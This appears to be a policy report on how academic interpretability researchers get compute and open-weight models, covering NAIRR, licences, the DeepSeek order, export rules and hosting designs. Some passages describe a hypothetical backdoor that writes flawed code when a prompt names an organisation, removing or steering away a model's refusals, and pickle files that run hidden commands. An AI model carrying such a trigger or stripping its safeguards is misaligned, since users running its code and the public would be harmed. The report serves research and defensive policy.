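FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* reported in January 2026 that Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. NSF aims to give many researchers access to the next level down. Zegura argued that academics don't need the very best machines, only ones close enough to them to test an idea and then scale it up. This is reasonable for most AI research, but the next level down may exclude the largest open-weight models from interpretability research, because a machine slightly too small for a model can't run it at full precision.

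NSF's newest programme will spend $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs, in which states, universities, companies and philanthropists pool their resources. NSF will pay for coordination, training and course development, but will again rely on partners to help build and run the computers. Those partners will presumably have a large say in what the computers are used for.

### Britain and the European Union

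The UK's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government's science department funds it, and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, invites applications. In November 2023, the government announced a large expansion and promised priority access to its AI safety body, now the AI Security Institute. This is a firmer commitment to safety research than NAIRR's focus area, but it benefits a government institute, and a doctoral student at a British university would still have to apply.

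The EU's AI Factories are built around supercomputers belonging to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body whose governing board represents the European Commission and the participating countries. National governments therefore have a formal vote on how the body is run, unlike American states in NAIRR. The AI Factories are largely designed to help start-ups and smaller companies develop AI, with separate calls for scientific projects. An interpretability group in Europe might be eligible for the scientific calls, but the programme wasn't created for that kind of work.

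Both programmes mainly award supercomputer time. As with NAIRR's GPU time, the student can choose her own model but has to get it running herself.

### An early proposal to provide models as well as machines

In 2022, while a federal task force was designing NAIRR, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that NAIRR should give academics access to trained models as well as computing time. They published the proposal on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

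They expected companies to stop letting people download their best models, because selling access through an API earns money and makes misuse easier to prevent. They also pointed out that studying a model costs far less than training one. A study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably used about 400,000 tokens (10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of 20 tokens each), at a cost of about $24. They rounded this up to $100 and calculated that spending five times that amount, $500, on each of the 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large model of the time.

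Anderljung and colleagues made three recommendations:

- NAIRR should build a platform through which researchers can use large models by API, with safeguards against misuse.
- Researchers should be able to spend their NAIRR computing budgets on this work, even when another organisation hosts the model.
- NAIRR should find ways to encourage companies, universities and government agencies to make their models available.

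They called this kind of arrangement structured access, meaning that researchers can use and examine a model without receiving a copy of it. The platform would have supported fine-tuning and interpretability research as well as ordinary prompts. Researchers would have had easy access to most models but would have needed to apply for those most prone to misuse. The platform would also have monitored use for suspicious activity.

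Anderljung and colleagues thought persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step. NAIRR could pay them, or protect their intellectual property with strong security. It could also expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to share it through the platform. They suggested starting with models made by academics, who would be more willing to share, and approaching companies once the system worked.

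NAIRR adopted something close to the second recommendation when it began allocating API credits. It has not built the kind of platform proposed, and its credits for closed models don't include access to internals. NDIF, a separate project, comes closest to that idea, but it serves open-weight models.

Their forecast was only partly right. Many companies kept their best models closed, but others published the weights of very capable ones, so academics now also need help running models they can already download. Anderljung and colleagues say little about this problem. They discuss how to obtain models for the platform, but not how to choose between them when memory is short.

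### Lambert's defence of NAIRR

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), defended the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in late 2024, when he expected it to disappear. His Interconnects essay, *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*, describes NAIRR as a bridge between the government, large technology companies and American science. He argued that academic laboratories were losing relevance because they could not expand as fast as the companies. If they fell too far behind, scientists would no longer be studying the AI systems that people used. He thought that building NAIRR five years later might be too late.

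He also preferred shared infrastructure to a government language model because it would let many groups build and study models. He had heard estimates that the government could find a few billion dollars for AI. If the government spent that money training its own model, he argued, most of it would go to Nvidia and only a few people would gain the expertise.

Lambert incorrectly predicted that NAIRR would end on 1 January 2025 unless Congress acted, though he said he would be happy to be wrong. He was open about his personal interest in NAIRR, having used its API credits in his own work. His employer is also one of NAIRR's partners.

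One of his two main objections to NAIRR's design was that placing it in NSF had largely excluded the Department of Energy, the federal agency with the most experience running very large computers. "Largely excluded" is fair, though NSF lists the department as contributing time on a supercomputer and on machines for testing new AI hardware, and as co-leading NAIRR's work on sensitive data.

Lambert's more important objection was that NAIRR tried to serve every kind of AI. He wanted it to concentrate on language models, since they were the reason governments had become interested, and to leave models for weather and the natural sciences until later. He acknowledged that this would mean telling some researchers their work was a lower priority. Ai2 has the same difficult conversations when it allocates its own compute.

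A narrower NAIRR that prioritised language models would probably suit the doctoral student. Reviewers would compare her proposal with others about how language models work, and the programme might have a better reason to pay for the software and staff that such work needs. But narrowing it would give more power to whoever set the priorities. An official who could prioritise language models could also decide which ones deserved attention. An oceanographer who uses AI to predict currents might reasonably object to being turned away from a national resource for AI research.

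### What companies give, and what they keep control of

Companies have made NAIRR much larger than its public funding alone would allow. According to NSF's list of contributions, Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society, and up to $250,000 more for applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Meta offered to collaborate on research into its Llama models. Anthropic offered API access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

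Anthropic's offer shows how a donor can influence research without interfering in any individual project. The company chose how many people would get access, which model they would use, and the subject, which was not AI safety. OpenAI's offer does pay for safety research, but only on models OpenAI provides.

Donated resources can also run out. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns applicants that NAIRR may remove resources once projects have claimed all that the donors offered. A group that has spent a year building its experiments on one company's cloud may have to move them for its next award.

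The conflict of interest is more serious when a company supplies both the model and the credits a researcher uses to look for the model's faults. She might worry that an unflattering paper would hurt her chances of further support, even if the company made no threats. The company's place on NAIRR's matching committee could add to this worry, because its representative may learn about a critical project before it begins.

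NAIRR has some protection against this. Independent reviewers select the projects before the committee matches them with resources, and researchers must make their results openly available. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can also ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its non-government partners. The student can use this option because an open-weight model can be studied on a public supercomputer, but a colleague who needs a developer's credits to test its closed model cannot.

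NAIRR's "deep partnerships" give companies a more active role, working directly with researchers on selected projects. The possible subjects and expectations vary by partner. This arrangement might give academics technical help they could not get elsewhere, but it also makes the company a participant in the research, which would be awkward for a study of whether that company's models deceive people.

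Companies also run access programmes outside NAIRR. In July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which offers selected researchers free use of its models. It was due to start with 10,000 participants that summer (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*). By comparison, Bruch reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The gap is smaller than it looks because a team has several members, but a single company can still reach academics on a scale that the national programme has not matched.

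Free use of ChatGPT gives only black-box access. That would help someone who uses AI to write code or analyse data, but not the student, who needs access to a model's internals. A programme of this size could still influence her field indirectly, because researchers who use a company's models every day may find it natural to study them too.

A report for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposed that an independent body mediate researchers' access to closed models, so that companies would not choose their own critics. This would address the conflict of interest better than NAIRR's present arrangement, in which donors set the conditions before anyone applies. But researchers would get no more than a text API unless the company also agreed to provide deeper access, and the mediator would need some way to persuade or compel it to do so.

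### When the government helps to build the model

The US Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. In August 2026 the department announced that it would also develop open-weight models. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the department was building the first one, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American company that makes open-weight models.

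The department invited outsiders to contribute open-weight models, supply scientific data and tests, or help adapt Genesis-Science-1 to particular fields. Anyone contributing a model had to document its training data and how they had evaluated it. The department wanted contributions to the first stage of training within a week of announcing the plan, and set a later deadline of 25 August for fine-tuning. It planned to invite more contributions about every three months.

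A week is very little time for a university group to prepare a dataset, so academics probably had little influence on the first round, though they may have more on later ones. But the department had already chosen Arcee as its partner and science as the model's purpose before it asked for contributions. It named fields such as biology, materials, fusion and high-energy physics, and uses such as laboratory assistants and substitutes for slow simulations.

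Lambert had warned against a government spending its limited resources on a language model, and this project comes close to that. But the model's weights will be open, so other people will be able to study and adapt it, which partly meets his objection. The project also gives the Department of Energy the larger role he wanted it to have.

NSF says it is providing $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, for a project led by Ai2 to build fully open models for science. NSF's share is more than twice what it will spend on NAIRR's operations centre over five years. The student could search these models' training data, whereas the kind of documentation the Department of Energy requires from contributors might tell her only what sort of data went into a model.

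Public money can affect which models academics study well before anyone applies for computing time. A model funded by a government agency is a natural candidate to run on that agency's computers, and the agency's staff will know how to run it. Funding for projects that use such models could add to the effect. Skinner reported that the Genesis Mission's first awards went to 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, and that the projects will share up to $5 billion. If many of these groups adopt Genesis-Science-1, they will have good reason to want safety researchers to examine it. However, findings about a model built to help physicists may not hold for the chatbots that most people use.

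## Legal and security limits on which models public institutions may host

The US Department of Energy is helping to build one open-weight model, while the Department of Homeland Security is removing DeepSeek's models from government computers. A university that wants to host a model for researchers has to check the developer's licence, any rules about the developer's country, and the terms of its funding. Officials wrote most of these rules for companies and government offices, so it is often unclear how they apply to a research computer.

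### What a licence lets a university do

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, Lawfare reported. OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss-120b, according to State of AI. Both are standard software licences that let people use, change and share a model's weights for almost any purpose. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping its copyright notice on copies. A university that runs GLM-5.2 on its own server and lets other people send it prompts isn't giving out copies, so it has almost no obligations under the licence, whether its users are students, outside researchers or paying companies.

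Meta's licence for Llama requires anyone who offers a service containing a Llama model to display the words "Built with Llama" and follow an acceptable use policy, which bans purposes such as developing weapons or writing malicious software. The policy for Llama 4 also forbids deliberately removing the model's safety measures. Read literally, that could cover an experiment that switches off a model's refusals to find out how they work. Meta has offered to collaborate on Llama research through NAIRR, so it seems unlikely to object to such a study, but the researcher would be relying on its goodwill.

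Meta also doesn't license Llama 4, which accepts images as well as text, to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that others have built with it. A public university in Germany is not obviously a "company", so the restriction may not apply to it. A cautious legal department could still refuse to host Llama 4, but it wouldn't have this reason to refuse GLM-5.2.

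A model's licence terms can also carry over to models built from it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, but the two smaller DeepSeek models that the eDIF team hosted are retrained Llama models, so Meta's conditions still apply to them. A developer can also change its terms between versions. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) noted that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Few universities would count as large commercial users, but an operator should reread the licence before moving to a new version of a model.

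### Whom the DeepSeek order binds

On 24 July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed an order that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. The order took effect immediately, although DHS did not publish it until October. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it doesn't ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

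| Who wants to run DeepSeek-R1 | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| A federal civilian agency | Banned without an exception |
| The Defense Department or an intelligence agency | Not covered; other rules apply |
| A university working under a civilian federal contract | Banned for that work if the contract has the relevant clause |
| A university with a federal research grant | Probably not covered |
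| A private company or individual | Not covered, apart from federal contract work |

A university's obligations concerning DeepSeek depend partly on whether its federal funding comes through a contract or a grant. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors whose agreements contain certain clauses must check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in the work, and report any use within three business days of finding it. Those clauses come from federal purchasing rules, which don't govern research grants, and NSF funds university research mostly through grants and similar awards.

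The order therefore probably doesn't stop NDIF from offering DeepSeek-R1 on Delta, which belongs to a university, not a federal agency. NSF could still add its own condition to future awards. The order can't be why Jetstream2 stopped hosting R1 on 4 May, because Mullin signed it eleven weeks later.

National laboratories have less freedom than universities to choose which models they use. Argonne, whose supercomputing centre takes part in NAIRR, is a Department of Energy laboratory that a contractor runs for the government. Its staff could be barred from using DeepSeek on their machines even if a nearby university, doing similar research with a grant, could use it freely.

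An agency can ask for an exception if it has a mission-critical need or can show that an exception would serve the national interest. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), written requests were due by 22 September, 60 days after the order. The order did not appear in the Federal Register until four weeks after that deadline. Research on whether DeepSeek's models are safe might serve the national interest, but a government scientist would have to persuade the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which rules on the requests.

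### Why it matters where a model runs

Most of DHS's reasons concern data that users send to DeepSeek. The company stores this data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access. Mullin also warned that prompts from government staff could reveal sensitive information, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

These are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's app and website off a government laptop, but they don't apply to a copy of R1 running on Delta. The app sends a researcher's prompts to DeepSeek's servers, while NDIF sends them to Illinois. The weights cannot send data by themselves, and DeepSeek has no way of knowing what she asks through NDIF.

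Some of DHS's reasons could apply to a local copy. It warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. But the research DHS cited for this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Those flaws are not evidence about the weights. A model can also come with code that an operator has to run to load it, which is a real risk, though the operator can check for it. DHS's concern that the models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful text applies wherever they run.

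The order covers DeepSeek's products in general, so a federal agency couldn't avoid it by running the weights offline. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries took a narrower step in February 2025, blocking access to the DeepSeek service on government computers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), recommends that policymakers base their decisions on how people deploy Chinese models. By that standard, a rule meant to protect data should treat an offline research server differently from an app.

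Several American states restricted DeepSeek before DHS did. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* names Texas and Virginia among the states with bans similar to those on federal devices, and IBTimes UK lists restrictions on government personnel in New York, Tennessee and Virginia. Governors announced these measures in early 2025, mostly to keep the app off state phones, laptops and networks.

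It is hard to say how state bans on DeepSeek apply to a state university. Its professors may be state employees and its laptops state property, in which case they couldn't use the app at work. Whether the same rule stops the university's computing centre from running downloaded weights depends on how the state defines an agency, a device and a DeepSeek product. A network ban could also block DeepSeek's website without affecting a model on a campus server. The answer will vary by state, and an operator who finds it unclear may well choose another developer's model.

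### What Washington is considering

White House officials told AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August 2026 that the government's voluntary tests of advanced models would not include open-weight models, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. President Trump had set up the tests by executive order in June. Bloomberg's account, in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, says the exemption includes Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that the government might test an exempt model later if its capabilities improved sharply. The White House published no rules, so the public accounts rely on unnamed people.

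Because of the exemption, a university hosting such a model doesn't have to wait for a federal test, but it also has no results from one to consult. Some government evaluations exist outside this programme. The House committees report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

American law has generally not restricted published weights. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced models but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the economic and social benefits of open weights currently outweighed their risks. The government withdrew the whole rule in May 2025. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States still had no legal tools for regulating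 published weights. The government has since been more selective about the AI it buys and uses, but the DeepSeek order limits which models government may run without restricting what developers may publish.

Congress is considering several measures, and none of them would directly forbid a university to host a model:

- **The Open-Source AI Leadership Act** would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries. These would cover risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) dates its introduction to 27 August.
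- **The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act** is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting technical features of closed American models, according to the bill's official title in US Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, according to an announcement from Rep. Gabe Evans's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill's assessments could help an operator decide whether to host a Chinese model. But the bill would also create an official category of "qualified" open models, limited to those that Americans develop and release. A funding agency could easily use that category in its own rules, which would make it easier for researchers to get computing time for an American model than for a Chinese one.

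The House committees' report goes further. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The grant restriction would not affect interpretability research, but Congress could put a similar condition on NSF grants, and that would apply to most American academics who need a shared computer.

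Another idea relies on embarrassing companies. The Trump administration has discussed making American firms disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, three people told Reuters (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). A university could easily make the same disclosure, and NTNU already does. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

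### China may stop some models from leaving

American universities could also lose access to new Chinese models because of a decision in Beijing. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

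- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold, but four have passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 2.8 TB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, two and a half times what NDIF's largest node has. The parameter threshold would therefore mostly affect models that academic services already struggle to run, but the top-ten condition could apply to much smaller ones.

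China's draft AI export curbs exclude technology that is already public, so universities could keep hosting the Chinese models they have. Regulators have also promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, including automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But developers rarely publish checkpoints, and the draft would require licences for important ones. A researcher who persuaded a Chinese company to share early copies of its model might also have to wait for government approval.

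*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reports that China's Commerce Ministry had already met leading developers to discuss limits on overseas access, including a possible ban on public release. In October, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The shift is only potential because the ministries took comments until 15 November and could issue automatic licences so readily that little would change. The sensible precaution for operators is to download models that researchers are likely to need while the weights are still public.

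### The EU's AI Act and its research exemption

A European university that hosts a model has to consider the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on "providers". For a general-purpose model, the provider is the person or organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. A provider has to document the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip much of the documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A computing centre that runs an unchanged copy of DeepSeek-R1 on its own server did not develop R1, so it doesn't take on these duties.

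A public institution could become a model's provider by retraining it heavily. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A student who trains a probe or fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples will use far less than that.

The EU AI Act's research exemption covers only AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that a student trains to lie so she can test a deception probe clearly qualifies, but DeepSeek-R1 doesn't, because DeepSeek built it for general use. A separate exemption for research and testing applies only before a model's release, so it doesn't cover work on public weights either. A university that hosts R1 for interpretability research still avoids most of the Act's duties, because it isn't the model's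 provider.

A university's legal obligations can change depending on what it builds around the model. If it turns the model into a chatbot under its own name, it may become the provider of that system and have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. If it used the chatbot to grade students, it would come under much stricter rules for high-risk uses once those rules apply. A service that only lets researchers run experiments carries far fewer obligations.

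### Why some people want stricter limits

Anthropic pointed out in July 2026 that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. It does not want a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But it considers powerful ones potentially riskier than closed models, because it is hard to monitor their use or keep safeguards on them.

The House committees put the cost of removing those safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that removing them takes only minutes for some models. He describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit organisation CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, although that doesn't show that the answer would have worked.

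In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the hackers used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that the stakes will rise as open-weight models become more capable.

A model could also behave in ways its users don't expect. A developer might train it to write sound code except when a prompt mentions a particular organisation, and an ordinary test would miss this unless it happened to include that name. The House committees warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This is a serious concern for a university that offers a model as a coding assistant, because its users will run the code. An interpretability researcher who only reads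 the model's activations faces much less risk.

### Why others oppose them

On 24 July 2026, the day Mullin signed the DeepSeek order, more than 200 organisations published a letter supporting open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists the signatories. They include Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI and Google, which are best known for closed models. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that openness still makes AI safer because many outside researchers can find a model's faults, and they ask the government to expand researchers' access to computing power.

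Anthropic agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that access for everyone helps defenders more than attackers. It argued that someone might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to develop. It wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the results should settle how risky an open model is. Both sides have money at stake, since many signatories sell processors or services for open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

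Other opponents of restrictions focus on marginal risk, the harm an action adds beyond what is already possible. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that anyone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon still needs practical skill, a laboratory and materials, and that closed models can provide much of the same written help. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and leave the lead in open models to other countries.

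MacCarthy would ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. He thinks opponents overstate how easily people could get around a ban, because most users download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large American cloud, and US law can reach both. Public universities would be among the easiest institutions to enforce such a law against, and they would be much more likely than criminals to comply. Unless the law made an exception for research, the models that failed their tests would become the hardest for academics to study.

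The best argument against applying a general ban to research computers is that if ordinary tests can miss hidden behaviour in Chinese models, someone has to look inside those models, and academics can do that only on a computer that runs them. A rule that keeps DeepSeek out of a tax office makes sense even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the office can use another one. But a researcher who wants to know whether DeepSeek's model has a hidden flaw has to study that model.

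### Releasing models in stages

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course, which it calls tiered release, in which a developer decides how openly to release a model based on a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that the model is safe. The developer might give everyone access to a model that passed the assessment, but limit a riskier one to certain people.

China's government also appears to be moving towards a tiered system. Cheung and Wang expect it to allow the free release of basic models, review more advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive inside the country. The proposals differ in who decides, since Beijing would give the final decision to officials rather than the developer. In its July article, CNAS describes a practical difficulty that they share. Nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so some models will end up in the wrong tier, and a dangerous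 model wrongly cleared for release will spread around the world.

Tiered release can protect people only if it happens before the weights are public. Anyone can already download the doctoral student's model, so the university hosting it can't choose a safer form of release. The university can still decide who uses its copy and how.

### When free hosting adds something

The marginal-risk argument is hard to dispute for a small model like GPT-2 small, because a criminal can already run it on a laptop without a university hosting it. The argument is harder to apply to the student's model, which needs twelve H100s at 16 bits. If a university offers free access to it, some people will be able to use a model that they could download but couldn't run themselves.

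The right comparison is with the next easiest way to do the same thing:

marginal risk of hosting = expected harm if the university hosts the model − expected harm if it doesn't

| What a malicious user wants | How to get it without the university | What free hosting adds |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Download them | Nothing |
| Replies from the unchanged model | Pay a commercial provider, if one offers it | A small saving |
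| Replies with the refusals switched off | Rent GPUs and modify the model | Money, time and technical help |
| Thousands of automated requests a day | Rent GPUs or pay a provider | Depends on the service's limits |

An attacker could rent the hardware for much less than it costs to buy. At 4 bits, the model takes 210 GB and fits on four H100s. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each GPU, the attacker would pay $12 an hour. A well-funded group could easily afford that and would have little reason to use a university's server, where someone might notice. Free hosting matters more to people with little money or skill.

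How much harm someone misusing a model could do depends on the type of attack. The Wilson Center's argument about laboratories and materials applies well to biological weapons, which a model can't make by itself. It applies less well to hacking, where the attacker needs only a computer and the model may do much of the skilled work. A university should therefore be more careful with a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, especially if no commercial provider offers it.

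The kind of access also matters. A text service leaves the model's refusals in place, although some users will find prompts that get around them. On a service like NDIF, a researcher can suppress refusals by changing activations, without changing the stored weights. Safety researchers need to do this to learn how refusals work, but it means an interpretability service can't rely on the model's own safeguards to prevent misuse.

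### What identity checks and logs change

A hosted model is safer than a downloaded one in one respect, because its operator can see who uses it and stop them. Anthropic's objection that nobody can monitor open weights applies to copies on private machines, but not to a copy on a university's server if the university keeps records.

Services differ in how much they check their users. NDIF gives a key to anyone who registers, whereas the eDIF team reviewed each application. Most universities can confirm that a user has an account at a recognised institution, and requiring this would keep out casual criminals with little inconvenience to researchers who have such accounts. It would also exclude independent researchers unless someone could vouch for them, and it wouldn't stop a thief with a student's password. Limiting the number of requests would help against such a thief, because a hacking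 campaign needs far more requests than most prompting experiments run by a single student.

Logs are harder to use well. A student testing refusals might send a model 10,000 requests for help with crimes, and an automatic filter would flag her before almost anyone else. The operator would need to know about her project in advance to tell her experiment from an attack. Prompts alone aren't enough in an interpretability service, because a harmless-looking question could come with code that changes how the model answers. NDIF could store each experiment's intervention graph with the prompt and check both if something went wrong.

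Such records would contain researchers' unpublished ideas, and some might reveal a forthcoming paper critical of a particular company. An operator that keeps them should limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period. For most models a university hosts, the records would prevent very little harm, because anyone who wanted to avoid them could use the same model elsewhere. They are more useful for the few models that are both dangerous and too large to run easily, where the university's copy might be the only one a malicious user could afford to use.

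## Letting researchers choose the models, with the arguments on both sides

Within legal and security limits, an operator could let researchers decide which models its computers run. There are at least five ways to do this, from a simple request form to credits that researchers spend wherever they like. GPU memory would still be scarce under all of them, so somebody would still have to decide who goes first.

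### Five designs

On a request form, a researcher names a model and explains why she needs it. Staff check that they are allowed to host it and that it fits their machines, then accept or refuse. Clemson University and the National Research Platform take requests in roughly this way. So does the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), the national laboratory's supercomputing centre, which announced its own text service for researchers in May 2026 (Collins, 2026). ALCF tells users who want a new model to contact its support staff, but its guide gives no criteria and no deadline for an answer. Once staff agree, the technical work can be quick. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind the service. An administrator can register a new model on a dashboard if one of the software's existing programs for running models supports it.

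An operator could also let its users choose the models. Staff would publish a shortlist of models that fit the hardware, users would vote, and the winners would stay for a fixed term, such as six months. Staff would still have a good deal of influence because they would draw up the shortlist. Alternatively, a committee of users could rank short proposals, much as panels of astronomers allocate telescope time. None of the services discussed so far appears to use either method, though others may. NAIRR's matching committee comes closest, but its seats belong to the organisations that supply the machines, not to the researchers who use them.

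A simple vote would probably not help the doctoral student, because most users of a general service want a good assistant and would outvote anyone who wanted a base model or an early checkpoint. A committee could set aside a place for such a model if its members understood why a researcher needed it.

On-demand loading gives the individual researcher the most control. She names a public model and says how long she needs it. Software finds free GPUs, loads the model and shuts it down when her time runs out. Staff set only the general rules, such as the maximum size and running time. Swiss AI has a working version called *sml*, a program that launches language models on a computing cluster with a few typed commands. *model spinning*, the guide to a similar tool, includes commands that start one Mistral model for 30 minutes and another company's model for four hours, each under the researcher's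 own computing account. Another command loads a checkpoint of the Swiss model Apertus from a folder on the cluster, so researchers can also run unpublished models.

The commands for the two short sessions use vLLM, which returns text but no activations. NDIF's on-demand loading gives access to a model's internals, but it is unclear who may start it. A centre can also offer a ready-made service as well as a launch tool. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, opened such a service in 2026 alongside the release of Apertus 1.5.

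A fourth design keeps a fixed core list and reserves part of the hardware for requests. ALCF does this on a machine called Sophia, where it has set aside ten nodes for the service. Five keep popular models loaded all the time, and the other five load other models from the catalogue as users ask for them. In June 2026 the catalogue had 24 chat models on Sophia, of which eight were always loaded and 16 shared the on-request nodes. Staff decide which models are in the catalogue and which stay loaded, while users decide which of the others run on the on-request nodes. Researchers have to ask for any model that isn't in the catalogue. An operator could go further and open the on-request nodes to any compatible public model.

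With credits, a funder gives the researcher a budget and she picks the provider. The provider decides which models to sell and what kind of access to include. NAIRR, for which Anderljung and colleagues proposed such credits, is only a partial example because each of its credits is tied to a particular company. Credits that work with any provider would let the student avoid a text-only service. NDIF points out that anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware, which could include rented GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the 2,400 hours she would need for her 420-billion-parameter model would cost $7,200. That is a small research grant, but much more than the $500 per student in Anderljung and colleagues' calculation. With $500, she could rent twelve GPUs for less than 14 hours.

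### One request, from the licence to the record

Suppose the student asks a service like NDIF to load her model, which it has never hosted before. The operator first has to check the licence, though part of this can happen automatically. Before her computer can send an experiment to NDIF, it must download a description of the model, without the weights, from Hugging Face. If the developer requires people to accept its terms, Hugging Face will refuse anyone who hasn't. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rely on this to keep unauthorised users away from a model. The automatic check confirms that the student may use the model, but someone at the university still has to check whether the licence allows the university to run it for other people.

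The next check is for code hidden in the files. A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain instructions. For years, the usual way to save a PyTorch model relied on pickle, Python's general tool for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function. A malicious uploader can add a step that runs a system command, and an unprotected computer will execute it as soon as someone opens the file. On a shared server, that command might copy other researchers' data or steal their passwords.

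A newer format, safetensors, avoids this problem. The file starts with a table giving the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed only by raw numbers, so a program can read it without running any code from the file. An operator could accept only this format, or convert older files on an isolated machine first.

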